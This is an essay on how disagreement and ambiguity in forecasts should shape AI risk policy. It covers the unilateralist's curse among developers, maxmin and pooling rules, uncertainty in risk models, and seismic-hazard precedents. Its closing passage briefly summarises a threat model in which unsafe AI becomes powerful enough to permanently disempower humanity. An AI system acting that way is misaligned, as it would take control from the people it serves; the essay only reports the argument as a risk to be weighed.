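When a rule needs everyone's consent, the most pessimistic estimate of its value determines whether it is adopted. Bostrom and colleagues treat this as the same problem in reverse. Suppose a treaty to limit dangerous AI has a true value of +1, and each of five governments can block it. If their errors in estimating that value are independent and normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, there is a 58% chance that at least one government will wrongly judge the treaty harmful and refuse to sign.

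Disagreement about forecasts makes a harmful release more likely when any developer can act alone. It also makes a useful treaty less likely when any government can refuse. National laws can restrain developers within a country, but the country with the most favourable view of a technology is the most likely to allow it.

Different forecasts also lead to different policies. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* links forecasts of AGI by the early 2030s to urgent investment in safety, and forecasts of the 2050s or later to governing today's narrower systems and avoiding excessive preparation. A legislature that decides by majority can act despite such differences because the member with the middle view casts the deciding vote.

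The political evidence for delay again mixes the effects of forecasts with those of competition. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) observes that critics of AI regulation, including the Trump administration, cite the risk of losing ground to rivals. A government could hold that view even if it agreed with everyone else about how capable AI will become. The paper also warns that the least cautious developer may determine the outcome, since even developers who try to act responsibly are likely to disagree about what is safe. This is a prediction, and how much actual racing or delay comes from differing forecasts remains unknown.

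### Learning from others and the value of dissent

The calculation for the five developers assumes that they ignore one another. But a developer that sees four capable rivals holding back has evidence that its own estimate is too high. *Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed* argues that people often mistake the unilateralist's curse for a flaw in collective action that affects all agents, but that agents who understand their own fallibility will act more cautiously.

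Bostrom and colleagues recommend that people in this position assume they are the most optimistic member of the group when they estimate the step's value. In their example, where a step is initially as likely to be harmful as beneficial, a person should act only if their estimate exceeds 0.54 when two people could act, or 1 when four could. The table applies several decision rules to the five developers, again assuming independent errors with a standard deviation of 1.

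| Decision rule | Chance of taking a harmful step (−1) | Chance of taking a beneficial step (+1) |
|---|---|---|
| One developer decides for all | 16% | 84% |
| Any developer acts if its estimate is above 0 | 58% | Over 99.9% |
| Any developer acts if its estimate is above 1 | 11% | 97% |
| The majority decides | 3% | 97% |

The higher threshold prevents most of the harmful releases and very few of the beneficial ones. It requires no communication, but each developer has to know roughly how many others could act and trust them to follow the same rule. Sharing evidence could work even better, but the evidence may be dangerous to share, and *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* predicts that racing will make developers more secretive. If Miller's explanation of share prices is right, even investors with their own money at stake don't fully correct for the winner's curse.

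Developers' errors are also unlikely to be independent. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* notes that forecasters and AI companies share social networks and incentives, which can lead them to make the same mistakes. Shared errors reduce the danger when any developer can act alone, because one developer is less likely to act against the judgement of the rest. But they also make a majority vote less useful. If the five developers share all their errors, a majority votes for the harmful step 16% of the time, compared with 3% if their errors are independent.

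Acting alone can also do good. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* draws on Bostrom and colleagues' concession that much historical progress came from people who defied their contemporaries. They cite Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked secret documents about the Vietnam War although most others with access to them would presumably have objected. Bostrom and colleagues reply that successes may be easier to remember than failures, and that defiance may have been useful mainly because people used to be too deferential. The historical record is also a poor guide to irreversible steps, such as publishing a model's parameters.

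Members of a group can keep their different views and still agree not to act alone, which Bostrom and colleagues sum up as "comply in action, defy in thought". In 1974, American microbiologists agreed to pause research on recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms, until they could discuss its safety. They settled on guidelines the following year. AI developers could also agree to vote before releasing certain systems. However, a vote among those able to build such a system would exclude anyone who had decided not to build one because it seemed too dangerous, so the result would be biased towards release.

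## When no single probability distribution can be defended

Two urns each hold 100 balls, all either red or black. Urn A has 50 of each colour, and you know nothing about the mix in urn B. You win $100 if you correctly predict the colour of a ball drawn at random. Many people don't care which colour they bet on but would rather bet on a draw from urn A than from urn B.

No single probability for urn B can explain this. Someone who prefers to bet on red from urn A must think red has less than a 50% chance in urn B. If they also prefer to bet on black from urn A, they must think black has less than a 50% chance in urn B too. The two chances have to add up to 100%, so they can't both be below 50%. Ellsberg (1961), in *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms*, argued that many reasonable people choose this way deliberately. They act as if bad outcomes were somewhat more likely than in their best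 estimates, without expecting the worst. Economists call this *ambiguity aversion*.

The evidence on how strongly people dislike ambiguity is mixed. Binmore, Stewart and Voorhoeve, in *How Much Ambiguity Aversion?*, looked for the odds at which people were indifferent between Ellsberg's bets and found that ambiguity aversion was only a secondary phenomenon. But people often don't have a single probability in mind. Ilut and Schneider (2022), in *Modeling Uncertainty as Ambiguity*, describe a survey that let executives at German manufacturers give a range of probabilities for their firm's sales growth. In any given quarter 25% of firms gave a range, and 70% did so at least once in four years. Neither result settles how a government should decide.

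### Maxmin and the safeguard example

Gilboa and Schmeidler (1986), in *Maxmin Expected Utility with a Non-Unique Prior*, suggested that people who know too little to settle on one distribution consider a set of them. They judge each option by its lowest expected utility across the set:

value of an option = min E_P[u], over all P in C

Here C is the set of distributions, P is one of them, and u measures how good each outcome is. The *maxmin* rule is to choose the option whose lowest expected value of u, across all the distributions in C, is highest. For losses, this means choosing the option whose worst expected loss is smallest.

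Gilboa and Schmeidler derived the rule from conditions on a person's choices. One of them, *uncertainty aversion*, requires that if two options are equally good, tossing a coin to choose between them is at least as good as either. In Ellsberg's example, tossing a coin to choose which colour to bet on gives a known 50% chance of winning from urn B, whatever the urn contains.

Suppose a government faces a possible loss of 1,000 and can prevent it entirely with a safeguard that costs 60. If the chance of the loss is 5% under every model, the expected loss is 50, and the government declines the safeguard whether it minimises expected loss or follows maxmin. If the chance is instead 1% under one model and 9% under a second, equally credible model, the average is still 5%, so a government that minimises expected loss still declines. A government that follows maxmin buys the safeguard, because the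 expected loss under the second model is 90, which is more than the cost of 60.

This is the clearest version of the strong claim. Averaging the models gives the government a 5% chance of losing 1,000 in both cases. Expected harm is therefore equal, no matter how bad a loss of 1,000 is, so risk aversion can't explain why the government should buy the safeguard in only one of them.

Maxmin doesn't always favour precaution. If the safeguard might cost either 20 or 100, its worst-case cost is 100, and the government declines it even though the models' estimates of the danger still differ. Ilut and Schneider describe a similar effect in financial markets. An investor who can't tell whether a share's average excess return is positive or negative may neither buy it nor bet against it, because both choices have a bad worst case.

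### The smooth model and minimax regret

Maxmin ignores how credible each model is. Klibanoff, Marinacci and Mukerji (2002), in *A Smooth Model of Decision Making Under Ambiguity*, give each model a weight and use the formula

value of an option = E_μ[φ(E_π[u])]

The inner average, E_π[u], is the option's expected utility under one model, π. The function φ adjusts that figure, and the outer average combines the adjusted figures using μ, the weights on the models. If φ is a straight line, the rule is equivalent to ordinary expected utility. If φ is concave, models that predict bad outcomes count for more than their weights would imply. Maxmin is the limit as ambiguity aversion becomes infinite.

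For example, suppose the government squares the expected loss under each model before averaging. With chances of 1% and 9%, the expected losses are 10 and 90, and their squares average 4,100. A sure loss of 64 has about the same square, so the government would pay up to 64 for the safeguard and buys it at 60. With chances of 3% and 7%, it would pay at most 54, so it declines.

Gilboa and Schmeidler distinguish their rule from *minimax regret*, which the statistician Leonard Savage suggested in 1954. To apply it to models, calculate how much worse each option does under each model than the best option for that model:

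regret = expected loss from the option − expected loss from the best option under the same model

The government can then choose the option whose largest regret is smallest. If it buys the safeguard and the 1% model is right, it has spent 60 to avoid an expected loss of 10, a regret of 50. If it declines and the 9% model is right, it has saved 60 but faces an expected loss of 90, a regret of 30. Declining has the smaller maximum regret, so the government declines.

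| Chance of loss in the two models | Average expected loss | Most a maxmin government would pay | Most the government would pay under the smooth model | Largest regret: buy / decline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% and 5% | 50 | 50 | 50 | 10 / 0 |
| 3% and 7% | 50 | 70 | 54 | 30 / 10 |
| 1% and 9% | 50 | 90 | 64 | 50 / 30 |

With only these two options, minimax regret means comparing the cost of the safeguard with the midpoint of the lowest and highest expected losses, so wider disagreement around the same midpoint never changes the choice. An assessor can therefore take ambiguity seriously without accepting that more disagreement calls for more caution.

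A drawback of minimax regret is that adding an option the government rejects can change its choice between the others. Suppose an insurer offers a policy that pays out more than the loss, with an average net cost of 100 under the 1% model and 30 under the 9% model. The lowest average cost under the 9% model is now 30 instead of 60, so the largest regret from doing nothing rises to 60. The largest regret is still 50 for the safeguard and is 90 for the policy. The government therefore switches from doing nothing to buying the safeguard, although neither the safeguard nor the danger has changed.

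### Using forecast dispersion to set the size of the set

Under maxmin, the width of the set of forecasts matters even when harm is exactly proportional to capability. Suppose each hour of task length causes $1 billion of harm. If the means of the defensible forecasts range from 80 to 120 hours, a maxmin government plans for $120 billion of harm. If they range from 60 to 140 hours, it plans for $140 billion. The harm added above the midpoint grows in proportion to the width of the range, whereas the effect of spread through a curved loss function grows roughly with the square of the spread. As Ilut and Schneider emphasise, a small amount of ambiguity can therefore matter more than a small amount of risk.

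To apply maxmin, someone has to decide how wide the set of probability distributions is. *Ambiguous Business Cycles* (Ilut and Schneider, 2014) uses disagreement among forecasters to set this width. People in the model consider a range of averages for future productivity and act on the lowest. When the range widens, they cut back as if they had received bad news, even if productivity doesn't fall afterwards.

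The range widens with the gap between the 10th and 90th percentiles of professional output forecasts. The idea is that a household consults experts before it decides, and is less confident when the experts disagree. Ilut and Schneider also limit the range to two standard deviations of productivity on either side of its average, which rules out forecasts that would do badly in the long run.

They estimate that changes in productivity and confidence together explain about two thirds of the business cycle, and that confidence accounts for about 70% of this, or nearly half of the total. In Ilut and Schneider's 2012 draft, which used professional forecasts only to check the results, confidence explained about 30% of business-cycle movements in output. The estimated importance of ambiguity may therefore depend a good deal on how the model uses the forecasts.

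Other studies conflict on whether disagreement signals harmful ambiguity. In *Pessimism, Disagreement, and Economic Fluctuations*, Pei (2024) finds that pessimism and disagreement among American households rise together in recessions, and explains both by a shock to ambiguity. But Gambetti and colleagues find that uncertainty does little harm to the economy when consumers disagree more. Since pessimism is a change in the average forecast, Pei's result doesn't isolate the effect of disagreement.

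If the set of probabilities comes from AI forecasts, errors that forecasters share would make it too narrow, and differences in how they define AGI would make it too wide. The set also depends on which panel is surveyed. Suppose AI causes a loss of 1,000 if the rapid scenario in Karger and colleagues' survey comes true, and nothing otherwise. The middle half of the economists gave that scenario between 6.7% and 20%, while the middle half of the Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel gave it between 10% and 30%. A maxmin government would pay up to 200 for a complete safeguard if it used the economists' range as its set, and up to 300 if it used the expert panel's. If it used the full range of answers, a single extreme forecaster could determine its policy.

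Professional forecasters of output learn every quarter how well they did, and Ilut and Schneider can use past data to limit the set of distributions. Transformative AI has no comparable record, so someone has to decide which forecasts are credible, and that decision may reflect caution as much as evidence. Klibanoff and colleagues raise this problem with maxmin in general, because a larger set can mean either that people know less or that they dislike ambiguity more.

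Surveys that ask forecasters for whole probability distributions could help separate ambiguity from risk in AI forecasts. Rossi, Sekhposyan and Soupre (2017) use such surveys to do this for economic forecasts in *Understanding the Sources of Macroeconomic Uncertainty*. Some AI surveys already collect percentiles, but not yet often enough to track ambiguity over time.

### Belief and plausibility

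Lohn suggests describing ignorance about AI risk with two numbers instead of one probability. *Belief* is the strength of the evidence that something will happen. *Plausibility* is one minus the strength of the evidence that it won't. In his example, a die has one star, two blank faces and three unseen faces, so belief in rolling a star is 1/6 and plausibility is 4/6.

Lohn writes an expert's view as a triplet [C, N, I], where C is certainty that a catastrophe will happen, N is certainty that it won't, and I is ignorance. The three add up to 1. Belief is C, plausibility is C + I, and Lohn calculates the probability as C / (C + N). For the die, the triplet is [1/6, 2/6, 3/6] and the probability is 1/3.

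The same probability can come from very different triplets. An expert who gives a 25% chance of catastrophe might mean [0.25, 0.75, 0], with no ignorance, or [0.001, 0.003, 0.996], with hardly any evidence either way. Plausibility is 0.25 in the first case and 0.997 in the second. This conversion to a probability is only one of several. Splitting the second expert's ignorance evenly between catastrophe and no catastrophe would instead give a probability of about 50%.

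People can agree on the evidence for catastrophe and still give very different probabilities. The sceptical and concerned groups, which gave probabilities of 0.001 and 0.25, could both have a belief in catastrophe of 0.0005. Their triplets would then be [0.0005, 0.4995, 0.5] and [0.0005, 0.0015, 0.998], and they would disagree only about the case against catastrophe and how much they don't know. Lohn thinks their stated reasons point to different beliefs as well, but nobody asked the questions that would settle it.

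To combine two independent experts, Lohn multiplies each part of one triplet by each part of the other. Suppose one expert is 15% certain of catastrophe and 85% certain of no catastrophe, and the other is 20% and 80% certain. Their agreement on catastrophe has a weight of 0.15 × 0.20 = 0.03, and their agreement on no catastrophe has a weight of 0.85 × 0.80 = 0.68. The remaining 0.29 is conflict, where one expert's certainty contradicts the other's.

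*Dempster's rule* discards the conflict and scales up the rest, which gives [0.042, 0.958, 0]. *Yager's rule* counts the conflict as ignorance, which gives [0.03, 0.68, 0.29]. The results also depend on what the experts meant by the remaining 85% and 80%.

| Interpretation of the remaining 85% and 80% | Rule | Belief | Plausibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignorance | Either | 0.32 | 1 |
| Certainty of no catastrophe | Dempster's | 0.042 | 0.042 |
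| Certainty of no catastrophe | Yager's | 0.03 | 0.32 |
| Certainty of no catastrophe, but each expert is only 30% reliable | Dempster's | 0.078 | 0.58 |
| Certainty of no catastrophe, but each expert is only 30% reliable | Yager's | 0.076 | 0.59 |

The same two answers can thus give a plausibility anywhere from 4% to 100%. Lohn recommends that policymakers keep asking for probabilities, but also ask how strong the evidence is for a catastrophe and how strong it is against one.

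Lohn acknowledges that these rules can produce paradoxes. Suppose one expert is 99% certain that AI progress will stall and 1% certain that it will be moderate, while another is 99% certain that it will be explosive and 1% certain that it will be moderate. Moderate progress is the only outcome that both consider possible, so Dempster's rule makes it certain, although both experts thought it very unlikely. Yager's rule gives almost total ignorance, which seems a better description of what the two experts know together.

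A government can't decide what to do from belief and plausibility alone. If it applied maxmin and treated a plausibility of 0.997 as the worst-case probability, it would pay up to 997 to prevent a loss of 1,000 for which there is hardly any evidence. Lohn expects that high plausibility may motivate stronger action on AI. But any danger that nobody has studied has a high plausibility, so a government can't use plausibility alone to set priorities.

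### Linear and logarithmic pooling

A government that wants a single probability has to combine its experts' forecasts. *Linear pooling* takes a weighted average of the probabilities, while *logarithmic pooling* takes a weighted geometric average of the odds. With equal weights on two experts, the formulas are

linear: p = (p₁ + p₂) / 2

logarithmic: p / (1 − p) = √[p₁ / (1 − p₁) × p₂ / (1 − p₂)]

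| Two forecasts | Linear pool | Logarithmic pool |
|---|---|---|
| 5% and 5% | 5% | 5% |
| 3% and 7% | 5% | 4.6% |
| 1% and 9% | 5% | 3.1% |
| 0.1% and 25% | 12.6% | 1.8% |

When experts disagree more but their average stays the same, the linear pool doesn't change. For small probabilities the logarithmic pool falls, so greater disagreement makes the danger look smaller, the opposite of its effect under maxmin. If the safeguard cost 40 instead of 60, a government that pooled estimates of 1% and 9% linearly would buy it, but one that pooled them logarithmically would not. Under logarithmic pooling, a single expert who says that a catastrophe is impossible makes the pooled probability zero, whatever the other experts think.

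The contrast is similar for capability forecasts. The two forecasters expect AI to complete 4-hour and 8-hour tasks, each with a normal distribution and a standard deviation of 2 hours. The linear pool has a variance of 8, half of it from disagreement. The logarithmic pool is a normal distribution centred on 6 hours with a variance of 4, so the disagreement adds nothing to the variance. The chance that AI can complete tasks longer than 12 hours is 1.1% under the linear pool but about 0.1% under the logarithmic pool. The logarithmic pool could badly mislead an assessor who worries about extreme capability if one forecaster is right and the other is wrong.

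Logarithmic pooling does handle new evidence more consistently than linear pooling. Suppose the experts who gave 1% and 9% both see evidence that multiplies the odds of catastrophe by ten. The logarithmic pool rises to 24% whether they update before or after pooling. The linear pool rises to 29% if they update first and 34% if they pool first. The two linear results differ because fixed weights don't shift toward the expert whose forecast fitted the evidence better.

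Lohn recommends logarithmic pooling when experts have read the same evidence and interpreted it differently. Pooling the triplets of the two experts who are each 30% reliable this way gives [0.052, 0.248, 0.7], so ignorance stays at 0.7. Dempster's rule lowers it to about 0.5 because it treats each expert as a new source of evidence. AI forecasters share so many sources that treating them as independent would probably make a panel look better informed than it is.

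### Bayesian objections and replies

A Bayesian represents all uncertainty with a single probability distribution and updates it as evidence arrives. When models give different probabilities, a Bayesian averages them, weighted by each model's credibility. If the 1% and 9% models are equally credible, the chance of loss is 5%, and it shouldn't matter whether the uncertainty comes from the world or from the models. A government that followed maxmin in 100 unrelated cases like this would spend 6,000 on safeguards to avoid expected losses totaling 5,000.

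Defenders of ambiguity aversion reply that the equal weights are also in doubt. Ilut and Schneider give the example of climate models that disagree about whether the sea will rise by more than a foot by 2050, but whose forecasts average to a one-in-three chance. If new research led every model to that average, a Bayesian would value insurance exactly as before, although it seems reasonable to be more confident in that figure. Klibanoff and colleagues similarly suggest treating a 20% guess that a particular expert is the best informed more cautiously than a known 20% chance in a lottery.

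The saving of 1,000 across 100 cases also assumes the cases are unrelated. If the same model turns out to be right in all of them, a government that never buys the safeguard loses either 1,000 or 9,000 on average, and it might reasonably pay 6,000 to avoid the larger loss. But a Bayesian can explain that choice with ordinary risk aversion, so the example doesn't support the strong claim.

A Bayesian also has a reason to treat models that disagree differently from models that agree when there is time to learn which is right. If the models give chances of 1% and 9%, a study that identified the correct one would let the government buy the safeguard only when the danger is high. This would lower its average loss from 50 to 35, so the study is worth up to 15. If both models give 5%, the government would learn nothing from such a study. The case for acting on the disagreement depends entirely on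 ambiguity aversion only when the government must decide before it can learn more.

Ambiguity-averse choices can also be inconsistent over time. Suppose an urn holds 10 red balls and 20 that are black or white in unknown proportions. One bet wins on black or white, and another wins on red or white. Under maxmin you choose the first, because its chance of winning is known to be two thirds, while the second's could be as low as one third.

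Then someone draws a ball and tells you it isn't white. Your bet now wins only on black, which might have no chance at all, while red has at least a one in three chance. You would want to switch. If the ball had been white, both bets would have won, so you would have had no reason to switch. You would therefore abandon your plan in the only case where it matters, even though you knew in advance that this case might arise. A regulator could similarly announce a rule for AI and then drop it after getting news it had always known might come.

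Economists have a version of maxmin that avoids this by working backwards from later decisions, and Ilut and Schneider use it in their model of the business cycle. In the urn example, you would choose the red-or-white bet from the start. The drawback is that you treat a bet with a known two-thirds chance of winning as if it might have no chance. The method also requires a fixed order in which information arrives, which is hard to specify for AI. Alternatively, you could commit to your first choice and ignore the later temptation to switch.

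Another objection is that the results depend on which models the government includes. Suppose it adds a third model that gives a 20% chance of loss, but thinks this model has only a 1% chance of being right. The most a maxmin government would pay for the safeguard rises from 90 to 200. Under the smooth model, using squared losses as before, it rises only from 64 to about 67, and the average expected loss rises from 50 to 51.5.

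Defenders can reply that Bayesians face a similar problem, since they also have to choose models and weights. Maxmin doesn't have to include every conceivable model, and Ilut and Schneider's limit based on past data is one way to exclude implausible ones. The smooth model reduces the problem further by giving weak models little influence. But it needs precise weights, and a Bayesian can ask why someone who has them shouldn't simply average the models.

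Klibanoff and colleagues answer that the weights describe what a person believes, while φ describes their attitude to not knowing. The economist Larry Epstein challenged the smooth model in 2010 with new versions of Ellsberg's thought experiments. In reply, *On the Smooth Ambiguity Model* argues that the model handles them naturally and still separates ambiguity from attitude toward it.

In principle, a person's bets on which model is right would reveal the weights they give the models. *Model and Predictive Uncertainty* (Denti and Pomatto, 2022) studies a special case in which the decision-maker believes that data can eventually identify the true model. That assumption suits a repeated event such as a cyberattack much better than a single catastrophe, because whether or not the catastrophe happened, the result would be consistent with both the 1% and the 9% model.

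## Carrying uncertainty through a quantitative risk model

A quantitative risk model turns estimates of how often things go wrong, and how badly, into an estimate of total harm. Some of its uncertainty is *aleatory*, which comes from chance in the process, such as whether a phishing email reaches a careless employee. Some is *epistemic*, which comes from lack of knowledge, such as not knowing what share of employees are careless. More research can reduce only the epistemic kind. A model that merges the two can estimate the average harm correctly but be badly wrong about the chance of many failures at once.

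### Probability of frequency

*On The Quantitative Definition of Risk* (Kaplan and Garrick, 1981) gives the two kinds of uncertainty separate names. A *frequency* is how often something happens over many trials, including trials nobody has run yet. A *probability* is a degree of belief about something unknown, which can itself be a frequency.

For example, if someone asks whether the next toss of a coin will be heads, you can answer with one number. If they ask what share of 10,000 tosses will be heads, you need a probability distribution over the possible shares. The answer about the next toss follows from this distribution:

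P(heads on the next toss) = ∫ φ p(φ) dφ

Here φ is the frequency of heads and p(φ) is the probability density you assign to that frequency, so the integral is the average frequency. You can't recover the distribution from the average, because a 50% chance of heads could describe either an ordinary coin or a trick coin that is equally likely to have two heads or two tails.

Kaplan and Garrick describe a risk as a list of scenarios, each with a frequency and an amount of damage. An analyst can use this list to draw a curve that shows how often damage reaches or exceeds each level. If the frequencies are uncertain, the analyst draws a family of curves. For example, one curve might be drawn so that the true frequency has only a 10% chance of being above it at any given level of damage.

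They objected to defining risk as probability times consequence, because that equates a rare disaster with a frequent minor loss. They also warned that reducing the curves to one number discards a lot of information, but they showed how to do it, by giving each level of damage a utility and averaging over all the curves. Their view is therefore compatible with basing the final decision on an average.

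### Two loops and ten deployments

*Quantifying the Contribution of Aleatory and Epistemic Uncertainties* (Jyrkama and Pandey, 2015), a paper on pipe failures in nuclear plants, reports that analysts typically separate the two kinds of uncertainty with a two-stage nested simulation. An outer loop draws a value for each quantity the analyst doesn't know, such as the true failure rate. An inner loop holds those values fixed and simulates chance events many times. Each pass of the outer loop produces one risk curve, and the passes together produce a family of curves.

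Suppose a developer deploys the same AI system in ten hospitals, and each deployment either has a serious failure in its first year or does not. In one case, the developer knows the failure rate is 5%. In the other, the rate is equally likely to be 1% or 9%, depending on whether the system has a hidden flaw, and all ten deployments have the same rate.

| Failure rate | Expected number of failures | Chance of at least one | Chance of three or more |
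|---|---|---|---|
| Known to be 5% | 0.5 | 40% | 1.2% |
| 1% or 9%, equally likely | 0.5 | 35% | 2.7% |

With a failure rate of p, the chance of at least one failure is 1 − (1 − p)^10. That chance is 9.6% at a rate of 1% and 61% at a rate of 9%, for an average of 35%. The chance of three or more failures is about 0.01% at the lower rate and 5.4% at the higher rate, for an average of 2.7%.

The average failure rate is 5% in both cases, but three or more failures are over twice as likely when the rate is uncertain, because a hidden flaw would affect every hospital.

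The effect of uncertainty on expected harm depends on how harm grows with the number of failures, just as it depends on how harm grows with capability. If the health service can cope with two failures but a third causes $1 billion of damage, uncertainty raises the expected damage from $12 million to $27 million. If the first failure does all the damage, perhaps by destroying public trust in the system, uncertainty lowers expected harm.

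A simulation will miss the effect if it draws a new failure rate for each hospital in the inner loop. Each deployment then has an independent 5% chance of failure, and the results return to 40% and 1.2%. Anything the deployments share, such as the same underlying model, belongs in the outer loop.

Adding deployments averages out random variation in failures, but not uncertainty about the failure rate. With 1,000 deployments and a known rate of 5%, the number of failures will probably be between 37 and 63. If the rate is either 1% or 9% and we don't know which, there will be about 10 failures or about 90, and almost certainly not 50.

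Epistemic uncertainty also strengthens the case for deploying in stages, because the developer can learn about the failure rate from early deployments. One failure in the first hospital raises the probability of the higher rate from 50% to 90%, and the chance of failure in the next hospital from 5% to 8.2%. If the developer already knew that the rate was 5%, the failure would not change its estimate for the other hospitals.

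Analysts can't always tell which kind of uncertainty they face. Researchers at PNNL, an American government laboratory, note that this ambiguity is well known, and that some analysts consider it unimportant if it doesn't affect what a study implies for a decision. In the hospital example, the ambiguity wouldn't affect a decision about one deployment but could change a decision about ten.

### A model of AI-enabled cyberattacks

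*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, published in December 2025, applies this kind of analysis to AI. Its nine scenarios range from phishing by amateurs to espionage by the most capable states. In each scenario, the annual harm is

number of attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per successful attack

The researchers first estimated these factors assuming attackers get no meaningful help from AI. They then estimated how the factors would change if attackers had unrestricted access to AI at two levels of capability. The lower level was the best available in October 2025, when leading systems completed 55% of the tasks on Cybench, a set of hacking challenges, and 12.5% of those on BountyBench, a set of real software vulnerabilities. The higher level was the ability to complete every task on both.

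Each distribution in these results assumes a fixed level of AI capability. It shows how unsure the estimators are about the harm from AI at that level, and leaves out uncertainty about how capable AI will become. The researchers note that the model could accept a probability distribution over capability levels, but they did not publish results for one.

Adding a capability forecast could change expected harm considerably. Suppose expected harm in one scenario is $100 million at the lowest capability level, $130 million at the middle one and $300 million at the highest. An assessor who is certain of the middle level expects $130 million of harm, while one who gives even odds to the lowest and highest expects $200 million. The assessor would also need a numerical scale of capability to isolate the effect of spread, because the model only ranks benchmark tasks by difficulty. To add up harm across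 the nine scenarios, the simulation would have to use the same capability level for all of them in each pass, just as the ten hospitals share one failure rate.

Most of the estimates came from a language model. The researchers approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine agreed to estimate the effect of AI in one scenario, ransomware attacks on small businesses. For each factor, the experts gave a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the true value lay in that range. For the other eight scenarios, the researchers had Claude Sonnet 4.5 answer as five imaginary experts, and one human expert checked the results for implausible values.

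The simulation picks one expert at random and uses that person's estimates for every factor before picking another. This keeps a pessimist's high estimates together. If the simulation mixed answers from different experts, one person's high estimate would often be combined with another's low one, and extreme totals would appear less likely than they should.

The wider risk distributions at higher capability don't necessarily mean that the estimators became less sure. If AI doubled every possible loss, the standard deviation in dollars would double too, even though the range would be just as wide relative to its centre. The researchers adjusted for scale in the ransomware scenario, which both groups had estimated. The human experts' distributions still developed heavier tails at higher capability, while the simulated experts' showed no clear pattern. The evidence that uncertainty itself grows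 with capability therefore comes mainly from nine people's estimates for one scenario.

The output also leaves out most of the inner loop. It is a distribution of *expected* annual harm, so it shows how unsure the experts are about the average year, but not how much harm might vary from year to year. A government could not use it to find the chance that losses will exceed $10 billion next year. The researchers acknowledge that decision-makers may prefer such a figure, and that the damage per attack probably has a fat tail, which experts find hard to judge intuitively. A fuller simulation would draw the number of successful attacks and the damage from each one.

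To find out where the uncertainty comes from, the researchers calculated *Borgonovo's delta* for each of the four factors. It measures how much the distribution of total risk changes, on average, when the analyst learns the true value of a factor:

δ = ½ E[∫ |f(y) − f(y | x)| dy]

Here f(y) is the distribution of total risk and f(y | x) is the same distribution once the factor is known to equal x. A delta of 0 means learning the factor doesn't change the distribution. All four factors contributed similarly and none explained most of the uncertainty, so much of it would remain even with better data on, say, the number of attackers. Since capability was fixed, the indices don't show how much uncertainty a capability forecast would add.

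The model does show how spread can enter an average unnoticed. For quantities such as the number of attackers, the researchers fitted a distribution whose mean is

(lowest possible value + 4 × most likely value + highest possible value) / 6

If the lowest value is 10 attackers, the most likely is 20 and the highest is 100, the mean is about 32. If the highest is only 40, the mean falls to 22, although the most likely value hasn't changed.

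In the scenarios for state espionage and for ransomware attacks on large companies, expected harm was lower with the AI of October 2025 than with no AI. The researchers think this was partly because the simulated experts expected AI tools to hinder attackers. Those experts also gave narrower and more symmetric ranges than the lopsided ones in the baseline, which lowered the average further. An assessor who saw only the averages might conclude that AI reduces the danger. The researchers advise against using the exact numbers for decisions.

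### The mean or a higher fractile?

Earthquake engineers have argued over what to do with a distribution of risk estimates. To assess the danger at a site, they collect the models that could describe it and weight each by how confident they are that it is correct, as *Confidence in Probabilistic Risk Assessment* (2023) explains. The result is a distribution of estimates of how often shaking will exceed a given level. *Comparison of the Ranges of Uncertainty Captured in Different Seismic-Hazard Studies* (Douglas, Ulrich and colleagues) reports that many studies publish the mean, the median and several percentiles of this distribution.

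Suppose five equally credible models put the yearly chance of shaking that would damage a nuclear plant at 1, 2, 3, 4 and 40 in 100,000, and the regulator allows at most 5 in 100,000. The plant passes if the regulator uses the median, which is 3, but fails if it uses the mean, which is 10.

McGuire, Cornell and Toro (2005) argued in *The Case for Using Mean Seismic Hazard* that anyone who needs a single figure should always use the mean. They considered this consistent with modern interpretations of probability and with established practice in safety goals and cost-benefit analysis. In the example, someone who gives the five models equal weight should believe the plant has a 10 in 100,000 chance of damage next year.

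Norman Abrahamson and Julian Bommer argued in the same year that designers should instead choose a fractile that reflects how confident they want to be that the plant is safe enough. One extreme model can pull the mean far above most of the estimates; in the example, the mean is higher than four of the five. Choosing a fractile also makes the degree of caution explicit.

But a high fractile isn't always more cautious than the mean. The 80th percentile in the example is 4 in 100,000, which would let the plant pass. If the most pessimistic estimate rose from 40 to 90, the mean would double to 20, while the 80th percentile would stay at 4 because it doesn't depend on how high the estimates above it are.

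Fractiles also depend on how analysts classify their uncertainty. One team might treat earthquakes as occurring at random across a region, while another models individual faults whose number and location are uncertain. If little is known about the faults, both teams will get about the same mean. But the team that models faults classifies much more of its uncertainty as epistemic, so its fractiles are further apart. A rule based on a high fractile could then require a stronger plant at the same site just because the analysts chose to model individual faults.

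Epistemic uncertainty affects the mean. *Comparison of epistemic uncertainty captured in probabilistic seismic hazard assessments* describes two large studies from around 1990 of nuclear sites in the central and eastern United States. Their median estimates for a given site were broadly similar, but one study gave a much wider range and therefore a significantly higher mean. The engineer Allin Cornell suggested in 1992 that when a study's range was unreliable, analysts could multiply its median by a mean-to-median ratio from better studies. This method treats the median as the more trustworthy part of a poor study but still accounts for uncertainty in the final figure.

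The mean is also philosophically hard to interpret. In *A Unified Probabilistic Framework for Seismic Hazard Analysis*, Marzocchi and Jordan (2017) argue that neither a purely subjective nor a purely frequency-based view of probability adequately explains what it represents. They propose a framework that allows for uncertainty about frequencies and lets scientists test models based on expert opinion against observations. Their work supports publishing the whole distribution, but a regulator still needs a rule for approving the plant.

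The mean seems the better default for a single design decision, since calculating expected harm requires it. Fractiles can serve other purposes, such as emergency planning. In *The Role of Epistemic Uncertainty Estimations in Seismic Safety Decision Making*, Liou and Abrahamson (2024) suggest that emergency plans could cover the damage expected if the higher estimates of shaking are right. A government could similarly base a deployment decision on expected harm and still prepare its emergency services for the harm predicted by the most pessimistic credible model of AI risk.

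### The argument that averages mislead

*'Dissolving' AI Risk*, Alex Bates's entry in a contest run by the philanthropic Future Fund, argued that people overestimate the danger from AI because they neglect the spread of their own estimates. The essay divides the path to catastrophe into six steps, adapted from a 2021 report by Joseph Carlsmith. One step is that safe AI is much harder to build than unsafe AI that looks attractive. Another is that the unsafe AI becomes powerful enough to disempower humanity permanently.

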